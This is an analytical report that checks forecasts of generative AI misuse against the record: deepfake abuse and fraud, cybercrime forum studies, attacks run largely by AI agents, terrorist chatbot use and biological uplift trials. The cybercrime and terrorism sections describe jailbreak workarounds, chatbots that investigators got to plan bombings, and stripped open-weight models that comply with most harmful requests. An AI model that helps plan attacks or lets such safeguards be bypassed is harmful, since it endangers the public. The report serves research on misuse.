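People used deepfakes for sexual abuse from the beginning. The technology site Motherboard reported on the Reddit videos in December 2017, and Chesney and Citron warned of wider abuse the next year. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornography made without the subject's consent. By July 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had created fake nude images of more than 100,000 women. Even before the 2020 election and the London ranking, an analyst who looked at actual use would therefore have ranked sexual abuse first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that the focus on elections can divert attention from other harms, and sexual abuse seems to be the clearest example.

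The largest known surge came on X in late December 2025, when users began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that it produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

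Both figures are extrapolations. The campaign group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. If only one in ten did, the total would still be about 300,000 in less than two weeks. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

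Surveys and official reports suggest that the problem extends well beyond one platform. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. A 260-fold increase in one year is too large to be mainly the result of better detection, though that may account for part of it.

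### Impersonation fraud

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report from February 2018, warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. The following year, an insurer reported that fraudsters had cloned an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them about $243,000. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. Marco Rubio warned about deepfakes in elections in 2018, and in 2025, when he was secretary of state, an impostor used an AI version of his voice to contact foreign ministers.

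There is no reliable official total for deepfake fraud. The FBI's complaint centre began reporting AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures, recording more than 22,000 complaints and losses of about $893 million, around 4 percent of all reported losses. These complaints cover any use of AI, not only deepfakes, so they include cases such as a chatbot promoting a fake investment. The count also misses many victims who never find out that a voice was cloned, and many more who never report the crime.

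Ordinary impersonation scams still take in much more money than deepfake fraud. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, that they lost $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, and most such scams need only a text message or a phone call.

In a prominent 2024 forecast, the consultancy Deloitte said that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total for losses from all internet crime that year. If the forecast covers all such losses, it was roughly on course in 2025, when they reached about $21 billion. If it covers only losses that involve AI, as many people who quote it assume, the official count of those losses is far below the forecast.

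### What each user needs

| User | People to deceive | Existing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandist | Many voters | Misleading edits, old footage and rumours |
| Fraudster | One victim at a time | Texts, emails and calls in an ordinary voice |
| Sexual abuser | Nobody | Photo editing, which takes skill and time |

A propagandist needs a large audience, which will include journalists and political opponents who want to expose the fake, while a fraudster can keep the victim alone and in a hurry. Suppose a fake fools one person in 1,000. A fraudster who calls 1,000 people and takes $20,000 from one of them has done well. If all the voters in a race with a million voters see an equally convincing political fake, it changes at most 1,000 votes, and some of the people it fools would have voted the same way without it.

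Fraudsters, too, have cheap alternatives to deepfakes, so they don't need one for every crime. A deepfake is most useful when the victim knows the person being impersonated, or when the sum is large enough to justify a convincing performance. The Arup case met both conditions.

A fake nude can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so labels and fact-checks do little to protect her. Before AI, making a realistic one took skill that few people had the patience to learn. Apps left almost nothing to learn. Grok also distributed the image by posting it where the victim and her followers would see it.

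The same comparison helps explain why American campaigns used deepfakes in 2026. A propagandist who replaces a misleading caption with a deepfake saves almost nothing, but a campaign that would otherwise hire actors and a film crew can save a lot. The campaigns also already had the money to pay to reach an audience.

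## Generative AI in cybercrime

Criminals can use generative AI to commit deepfake fraud, write scam emails, look for flaws in software and carry out parts of a computer break-in. Forecasters expected all of these uses, and the target dates for two of their best-known sets of predictions have passed. The extent of AI's effect on cybercrime is still in dispute. Researchers who study cybercrime forums find little disruption, while AI companies have caught attackers who used AI to do most of the work.

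### The 2018 predictions

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sets out how attackers might use AI. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which suggests a deadline of February 2023. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the 26 contributors, gave a longer period in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, where he said the report imagined the world "in the next five to ten years".

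The table compares their main ideas about hacking with the public record at both dates.

| Predicted use of AI | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages tailored to each victim | Mostly demonstrations | Common |
| Finding software flaws and writing exploits | Mostly research | A few confirmed criminal cases |
| Carrying out much of a hacking operation | No known case | Several known cases |
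| Talking to ransomware victims | No known case | At least one gang has advertised it |
| Choosing victims by wealth and willingness to pay | Little known use | Some use in setting ransom demands |
| Overwhelming websites with humanlike bots | Little known use | No well-documented large case |

Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and they expected attacks to grow only if defenders failed to prepare. Their scenarios have held up well as a guide to what AI would be able to do, though only just within five years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Anyone who read them as a forecast of routine criminal use by early 2023 would have overestimated uptake. Most of that forecast has already come true if the period is extended to ten years.

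One reason for the delay is that criminals took up new technology more slowly than Brundage and colleagues assumed. They wrote that cybercriminals "quickly adopt emerging technologies", and gave Bitcoin payments for ransomware as an example. But ransomware gangs took years to make much money with Bitcoin. Brundage and colleagues also took much of their evidence from demonstrations. In one, the security company ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got many people to click on a link. A state with enough staff had less need of such a tool. Russian hackers had already sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, probably without AI.

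The most dramatic scenario has not come close to happening. In it, a criminal group uses AI to find dozens of new exploits for a ransomware program called WannaLaugh, and tens of millions of people each pay €300. Even ten million payments would total €3 billion, more than twice what ransomware gangs took in their best year. Real gangs instead shifted toward demanding large sums from far fewer victims.

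Brundage and colleagues also cited a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. They knew of no publicly documented case at the time, but pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell an AI's work from a person's or from simple automation. Nobody could therefore be sure whether the survey's forecast had come true, even though it had a clear date.

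### The British forecast to 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, assigns a probability range to words such as "likely", which should make its forecasts easier to score. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* was published on 24 January 2024 and covered the following two years.

| Judgement | Stated likelihood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
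| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain (95% or more) | Probably true, but unmeasured |
| AI will be used more to deceive victims | Highly likely (80–90%) | True |
| Criminals' use of AI to gain access will add to the ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | Plausible, but unmeasured |
| Only attackers with expertise, resources and good training data will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely (80–90%) | True in 2024, doubtful by late 2025 |
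| More advanced uses will appear before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | No known case |

The first judgement is about what AI causes, so a rise in attacks can't confirm it. According to the assessment, increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks had been increasing for years before ChatGPT, and better organisation among criminals would produce the same signs. Less than a year into the forecast, NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) stated that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but NCSC had made the forecast itself.

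NCSC also stated its ransomware forecast more strongly in the announcement than in the assessment itself. The headline was "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", but NCSC wrote in the assessment only that AI would "likely contribute" to the threat. Ransom payments in 2024 and 2025 were below their 2023 peak, while gangs listed more victims. Whether the headline was right therefore depends on whether the threat is measured by payments or by listed victims.

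The NCSC's main mistake was to assume that attackers would need good data of their own to train AI for advanced work, which would keep such work in the hands of states and rich criminal groups. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, a commercial product that anyone could buy, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. A forecast that gave an 85 percent chance of sophisticated use staying within the expected group has a Brier score of 0.72 if this case counts as an exception, and 0.02 if it doesn't.

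The assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The agents of 2025 fell well short of that, so the assumption held and doesn't excuse the error.

### The forecasts still running

It is too early to judge the accuracy of NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. In 2024 the agency had expected AI to help mainly with deceiving people. In the 2025 report, it expected the most significant development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. It still thought only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term, but warned that "technical surprise is likely".

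The NCSC's boldest judgement is that fully automated, start-to-finish advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027", which means a 25 to 35 percent chance. It said skilled people would have to stay involved. The known cases have come closer to full automation than many people expected in May 2025, but people still chose the targets and took part at important points. The NCSC didn't specify how much a person can do in an attack that still counts as fully automated, or whether the period ends at the start or the end of 2027, and whether the forecast proves right may depend on these details.

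In a 2026 lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. This forecast improves on those about "the threat" because it predicts uptake, but "at scale" needs to be defined by a number of victims.

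### What people say on cybercrime forums

The largest study of criminals' own discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas. They used a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

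Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics identified by a computer model. An AI model selected the remaining 2,603 for their relevance to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes it. About a fifth of the AI model's selections were irrelevant, and the rest made coding look far more important than it was. Other uses were more common in the random samples.

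Those other uses were mostly low-cost schemes that criminals had already automated. People used AI to fill websites with text to earn advertising money, to make social media bots seem more human, and to chat with the victims of romance scams. Profits were often small. Some website owners complained that they were losing visitors to Google's AI summaries, and some romance scammers thought that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

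Hughes and colleagues found much less change in hacking. Skilled users saved some time on ordinary programming, as they would in a legal job. Beginners got little from AI because they couldn't spot its mistakes and could already get ready-made scripts. These scripts cost almost nothing, or are free, and need no debugging, so the switching condition is hard for beginners to meet. Many also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't give them.

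"Dark" chatbots attracted a lot of attention but apparently little use. Members asked for free access and speculated about what the tools might do, but the study found no significant evidence that they helped beginners produce working tools. The apparent developers of one well-known product shut it down and admitted that it was no better than ChatGPT with its restrictions removed. From late 2024, members also complained that workarounds for the restrictions on mainstream models usually stopped working within days. The study concludes that such safeguards add enough difficulty to limit large-scale misuse, even though determined people can get past them.

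Hughes and colleagues then added data up to 10 July 2026 and selected 575 threads for close reading. The main change was that forum members widely adopted Claude for ordinary coding from January 2026, about when the software industry did. Some also used agents for dull administrative work. But beginners still struggled, and many people announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

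The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups and government hackers. Successful criminals may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had really changed hacking, sellers would have appeared with tools, guides and services, as they did after earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for older technology but weaker for AI, because criminals who can use an ordinary subscription may have little need for specialist sellers. When forum members asked for certain AI-powered bots, others told them to use the mainstream companies' products directly.

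### AI and the stages of fraud

In a November 2026 study of the Dread forum, Sundriyal and colleagues asked at which stages of fraud people talk about AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026, and sorted nine communities into six stages.

| Stage | Main subject | AI mentions | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
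| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Talk of AI is concentrated in the early stages overall, as the study describes, but the shares don't fall steadily from one stage to the next. People who forge documents mention AI about as often as people who discuss fraud methods, and twice as often as people who trade card data. Most of the difference is between hacking and all other activities.

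The last two stages do seem to lag, though the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw counts. Outside the hacking community, about 0.14 percent of posts and comments mention AI. At that rate, the banking community would have had about 9 mentions instead of 3, and the laundering community about 15 instead of 5.

Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that the long delay before these two communities mentioned AI could serve as a first estimate of how much warning the early stages give. This estimate is based on very little data. The banking community mentioned AI about once a year on average after ChatGPT's release, so even at a steady rate, the first mention would often take a year or more.

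AI seems to have become an ordinary subject among hackers. After ChatGPT's release, posts about AI in the hacking community drew no more comments than other posts. In the communities that trade card data, posts about AI drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that AI is still a novelty there.

Their search used 32 expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", and did not count the word "AI" by itself. It would also miss anyone who used AI without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a seller with limited skills who relied on Claude to develop ransomware and offered the ransomware for $400 to $1,200 on several dark-web forums, including Dread. Such a seller has no need to mention AI in an advertisement.

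### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Unlike researchers who study forums, AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of the 832 people used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 560 asking for help with malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move through a network after a break-in. This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would give attackers little or no help with that stage. But Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a shift over the year towards work inside networks and away from scam emails.

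Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. They conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

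Changes in detection could greatly alter the share of riskier accounts in the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample for the first half of the year contained 300 low-risk accounts and 150 riskier ones. If the company then began to block most low-risk users before they left much of a record, the second-half sample might contain only 120 low-risk accounts but still 150 riskier ones. The riskier share would rise from 33 to 56 percent even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Four-fifths of these had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

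The score measures how worrying a case is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A person who makes working malicious software gets points even if nobody uses it. This is sensible for a company deciding which users to investigate first, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm. Many of these accounts show the uptake stages of interest, acquisition or trial, but only some show success.

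One result challenges the forum studies. The least skilled people in the sample asked Claude for help with about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic infers that AI now does things for less skilled attackers that they once couldn't do themselves. AI clearly lets them attempt more, but the comparison doesn't show how often they succeed, and beginners on the forums complain that they start confidently and then fail.

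### Attacks run largely by agents

The clearest evidence of a change comes from individual campaigns. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. When it made the case public in November, the company estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. Some of Claude's results were exaggerated or made up, so the operators had to check them.

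Guru and colleagues gave this campaign the maximum risk score of 100, even though dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. It stood out because the attackers had built a system that let the AI carry out successive steps by itself. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal questioning whether such methods had made much difference, given how often they failed. But an attacker who can try 30 targets with a few people may not mind a high failure rate.

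Criminals with fewer resources have since run large campaigns. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker usually gave up on well-defended systems and moved to easier ones. The PaperCut attacker of August 2026 also used AI agents to break into hundreds of organisations, but rarely gained full control.

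In these cases, AI lets a few people attack many targets, and most of the success comes where defences are weak. This is close to the 2018 report's prediction that AI would weaken the trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality, although quality has so far increased less than quantity.

### The 84 percent claim

The claim that AI is linked to 84 percent of ransomware attacks can't be compared with any of this evidence unless "linked" has a definition. If a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, one analyst might link all its later attacks to AI and another might link none.

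In 2025, a working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security examined more than 2,800 incidents and reported that about 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2024 were "AI-driven". But the figure counted attacks by groups that the paper classed as users of AI, without requiring evidence that each attack involved AI. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper classed almost every major ransomware group this way without good evidence. MIT took the paper down that autumn.

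This method can greatly inflate a figure. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of them use AI in 5 percent of their attacks. Counting every attack by those eight gangs links AI to 80 percent of all attacks, while counting only the attacks that used AI gives 4 percent. An 84 percent figure could be correct by the first count, and a company could still learn almost nothing from it about how AI affects its risk.

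Counting the attacks that involve AI does not show whether AI made a difference. Criminals, like software companies, now use AI for much of their everyday work. As this becomes normal, the share of attacks "linked to AI" will approach 100 percent, even if attacks become no more common or damaging. Forecasters need to specify the uplift AI gives criminals, such as more victims per attacker or less time per attack.

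### Why the sources disagree

| Source | People it can observe | What it counts as AI use | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open forums and chat channels | Discussion of AI, read in context | July 2026 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Members of nine Dread communities | A post or comment with a listed term | January 2026 |
| Guru and colleagues | Claude users whom Anthropic caught | Requests to Claude | March 2026 |
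| Incident reports | Attackers whom investigators traced | Signs of AI in an actual attack | August 2026 |

The sources mostly observe different people. Anthropic's data includes spies who use Claude and never post on a forum, while the forum data includes teenagers who ask for a free chatbot and may never attack anyone. RUSI reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters involved states. The NCSC therefore has good reason to worry about capable attackers, even if ordinary cybercriminals have changed very little.

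The sources also have different interests. Security companies sell protection, so alarming figures can bring in customers. Anthropic benefits if people see its models as powerful and its investigators as vigilant, though it also has reason not to advertise that criminals use its product. Hughes and colleagues have no product to sell, but they are openly sceptical of the AI industry's claims, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic". Other academics can apply for access to their data and check their reading of it, but outsiders can't check the private conversations behind Anthropic's scores.

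None of these interests proves a finding wrong. Anthropic's accounts of particular campaigns are stronger evidence than its risk trend, because a campaign has victims and leaves traces that others can sometimes examine. The forum studies are better evidence of what most small-time criminals do than of what the best hackers can do.

### Whether the older findings still hold

AI has improved quickly since much of this evidence was collected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help, based on how long the tasks would take a person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the earlier rate, the length would have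 grown more than fourfold between the end of the Dread data in January 2026 and early December.

Some criminals can now use AI agents to do what few could do before, so the finding that AI has barely changed the technical side of cybercrime no longer holds in general. It fairly described open forums up to the end of 2025, and Hughes and colleagues still found no major disruption there by July 2026. But Google has since confirmed that criminals used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw, and the PaperCut campaign came a month after the forum data ended.

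The finding that beginners gain little is holding up better, though the Amazon case is an exception. Criminals will probably keep preferring ready-made scripts where those scripts still work. That preference could fade quickly if agents become reliable enough that beginners no longer have to spot their mistakes, because beginners would then have almost nothing to learn. Companies can slow this by restricting their strongest models and blocking harmful requests, as Anthropic now does.

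Making money from cybercrime remains difficult even for people with good tools. The PaperCut attacker had no obvious way to profit from most of the break-ins, and forum members who finish programs with AI often fail to sell them. Dread's users mention AI least in connection with laundering, which every profitable fraud eventually needs. An attacker who can break into ten times as many companies won't earn ten times as much unless they can also profit from the extra break-ins and launder the money.

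## Generative AI in terrorism and biological weapons

Most forecasts about AI in terrorism and biological weapons can't be scored yet, because many have no deadline and the most careful biological ones concern 2028. But some predictions can already be compared with events, including how soon AI would pass certain tests and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The errors so far have gone in both directions, so these forecasts may not repeat the pattern of earlier bioterrorism forecasts, which overshot.

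### Why sceptics think the threat is overstated

Sceptics among terrorism researchers judge a new technology by its capability (what it can do for a terrorist), availability (how easily a terrorist can get and use it) and effect (what it achieves physically and psychologically). These three criteria condense two older checklists of what makes a tool attractive to violent groups, one of them Cronin's. Nobody has properly tested either checklist against data.

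Generative AI chatbots are cheap, easy to use and available to nearly everyone, although only 13 percent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, use the internet.

Sceptics expect AI to speed up terrorists' work more than to give them new capabilities. AI can write and translate propaganda in bulk and gather information about a target, but terrorists could already do this with search engines and ordinary software. A chatbot's mistakes can also mislead them. New kinds of weapons designed with AI are still mostly hypothetical, and building one would take a lot of skill.

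The sceptics' best argument is that ten times as much propaganda won't bring in ten times as many recruits, because people have limited attention and resist messages that clash with what they believe. Jihadists may also distrust machine-written religious material. The evidence from elections supports the sceptics, since cheaper fakes did little to help propagandists reach and persuade people.

Sceptics add that terrorists have quickly taken up new ways of communicating, from newspapers to livestreaming, but have mostly kept to familiar weapons. They also warn that exaggerated fears do harm. The fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The sceptics accept that terrorists will use AI but doubt that it will change terrorism much.

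### Experiments by Islamic State supporters

The public record of the Islamic State's use of AI mostly fits the sceptics' view. Broekaert and Clarke recount in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. That August, an unofficial media outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Others debated whether Islam allowed this, and later videos blurred the presenter's face. Supporters also used chatbots for translation.

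In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's advice was shallow, suggesting, for example, that readers ask a chatbot for modest fashion business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the group a larger audience or more recruits.

They don't find this reassuring, because clumsy experiments often come before effective use, as they did with drones. Rassler and al-'Ubaydi (2021), in *Anticipating Future Directions of Tech-Enabled Terror*, also recommend studying failures. In 2012 their colleagues at the Combating Terrorism Center noticed jihadists on internet forums discussing how to counter American drones and how to use drones themselves. The center began mapping every known case of terrorist interest in drones, and had been studying the subject for years when the Islamic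 State first killed with a drone.

The drone example shows that analysts can learn from experiments what to watch, but like the adoption curve, it is limited because it describes a case that succeeded.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but likelier ones, such as better propaganda, only moderately worse. They call it "almost certain" that more attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask chatbots for personal advice, but this will probably come true just because more people use chatbots for everything. They also think it "highly likely" that the group will use AI to aim messages at very small audiences. This second forecast is a better test of their view, although they give no date.

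### Plots in which attackers consulted chatbots

In *Tell me how to make a bomb*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, but it includes mass violence as well as terrorism.

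The table shows four cases in which people used AI for very different purposes. The cases come from ICCT, Broekaert and Clarke, DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) and McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

| Case | Reported use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, April 2025 | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | Arrest, with no sign of an imminent plot |
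| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Help with writing a manifesto | A 16-year-old stabbed classmates |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Research on making bombs | Deadly explosion |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible help with planning a school attack | Arrest |

The Finnish attacker used a knife, so the chatbot's help with his manifesto did little to make the attack possible. In the more serious Delhi case, Indian investigators say that the accused, who had links to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT while developing explosive devices. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), the misuse "directly contributed" to the explosion. Investigators can show from chat logs that the accused asked for help, but it is much harder to show that the accused needed it.

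*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a notable rise in plots and attacks involving AI. Some rise was likely even if AI made no difference to terrorism, because chatbots became more popular in general and investigators learned to look for chat logs. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks that involve AI, but not more attacks because of AI. A count of cases can show whether more attacks involve AI, but not whether AI caused additional attacks.

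Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person can find most of the information anyway. He worries more that a chatbot can act as a "bomb-making coach" that answers questions as they come up. Some lone attackers used to get this kind of help from "virtual planners", members of terrorist groups who guided them online from war zones. Dass thinks some attackers have now moved to chatbots. Switching is easy because a chatbot is nearly free, replies at once, and doesn't require the attacker to give up a familiar weapon. But the company running the chatbot may report the conversation to the police.

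### What former Boko Haram members described

The best evidence of organised use comes from Nigeria. Until recently, experts judged from traces left online that groups such as Boko Haram used AI largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, instead held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions.

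HSToday reports in *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* that they told her both factions used chatbots to help with weapons, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Each faction set up a special unit that paid for subscriptions, asked the chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

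Some of the advice was ordinary. One man said AI had taught the group that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200. Another described using AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Others said it had made their bombs more powerful.

These are the memories of former members, some of whom may have exaggerated. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and she doesn't claim that any attack happened only because of AI. Most of her evidence concerns 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether the same methods would get past today's safeguards.

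The view that jihadists used AI mostly for propaganda underestimated their uptake. Foreign trainers were teaching commanders to use chatbots as early as 2023, but Juelich's study was not published until July 2026. The sceptics' broader claim, that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them new powers, has held up better. Their point about internet access looks weaker. Many people around Lake Chad, where the factions operate, are offline, but a few laptops and a trained unit were enough to serve a whole faction.

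### What chatbots will answer

Tests of chatbots can show how much help is available to terrorists, but they aren't evidence of uptake. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that US federal investigators posing as members of the public got four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily provide.

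ICCT and DW both describe this result as a third of the models giving help, which is a different finding. Governments could concentrate on the unsafe models if they made up only a third of the total, but the problem is much wider if nearly all the models sometimes give harmful answers.

Two open-weight models with their safety controls removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Users can run such models on their own computers, where no company sees the questions. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters recommending local models for this reason. If more terrorists follow that advice, public case counts will miss a larger share of real use.

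### The 2025 survey of biological risk

The forecasts about biological weapons are more precise. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

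| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards would protect AI models from being tricked into giving harmful answers and legally require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, they would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The forecasts give a number for each scenario, which makes them much more useful than a warning that AI "could" cause a pandemic.

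The experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most expected AI to reach the levels in the survey between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team of virologists on the written test. Forecasts of 2030 or later for this result were too late by about five years or more.

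If forecasters had followed the survey's second row, they would then have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later asked another 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028, their median was again 0.3 percent. The two groups contained different people, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result suggests that the later group either didn't know about o3's score or didn't think a written test mattered so much.

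The 77 forecasters' estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether beginners with a chatbot could do practical laboratory work, which a written test can't show. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

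Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

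The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

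The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. During the study, the AI group came to believe less that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Beginners also struggle to notice when a chatbot is wrong, as many would-be hackers found too.

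Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry and colleagues collected predictions before the results came out.

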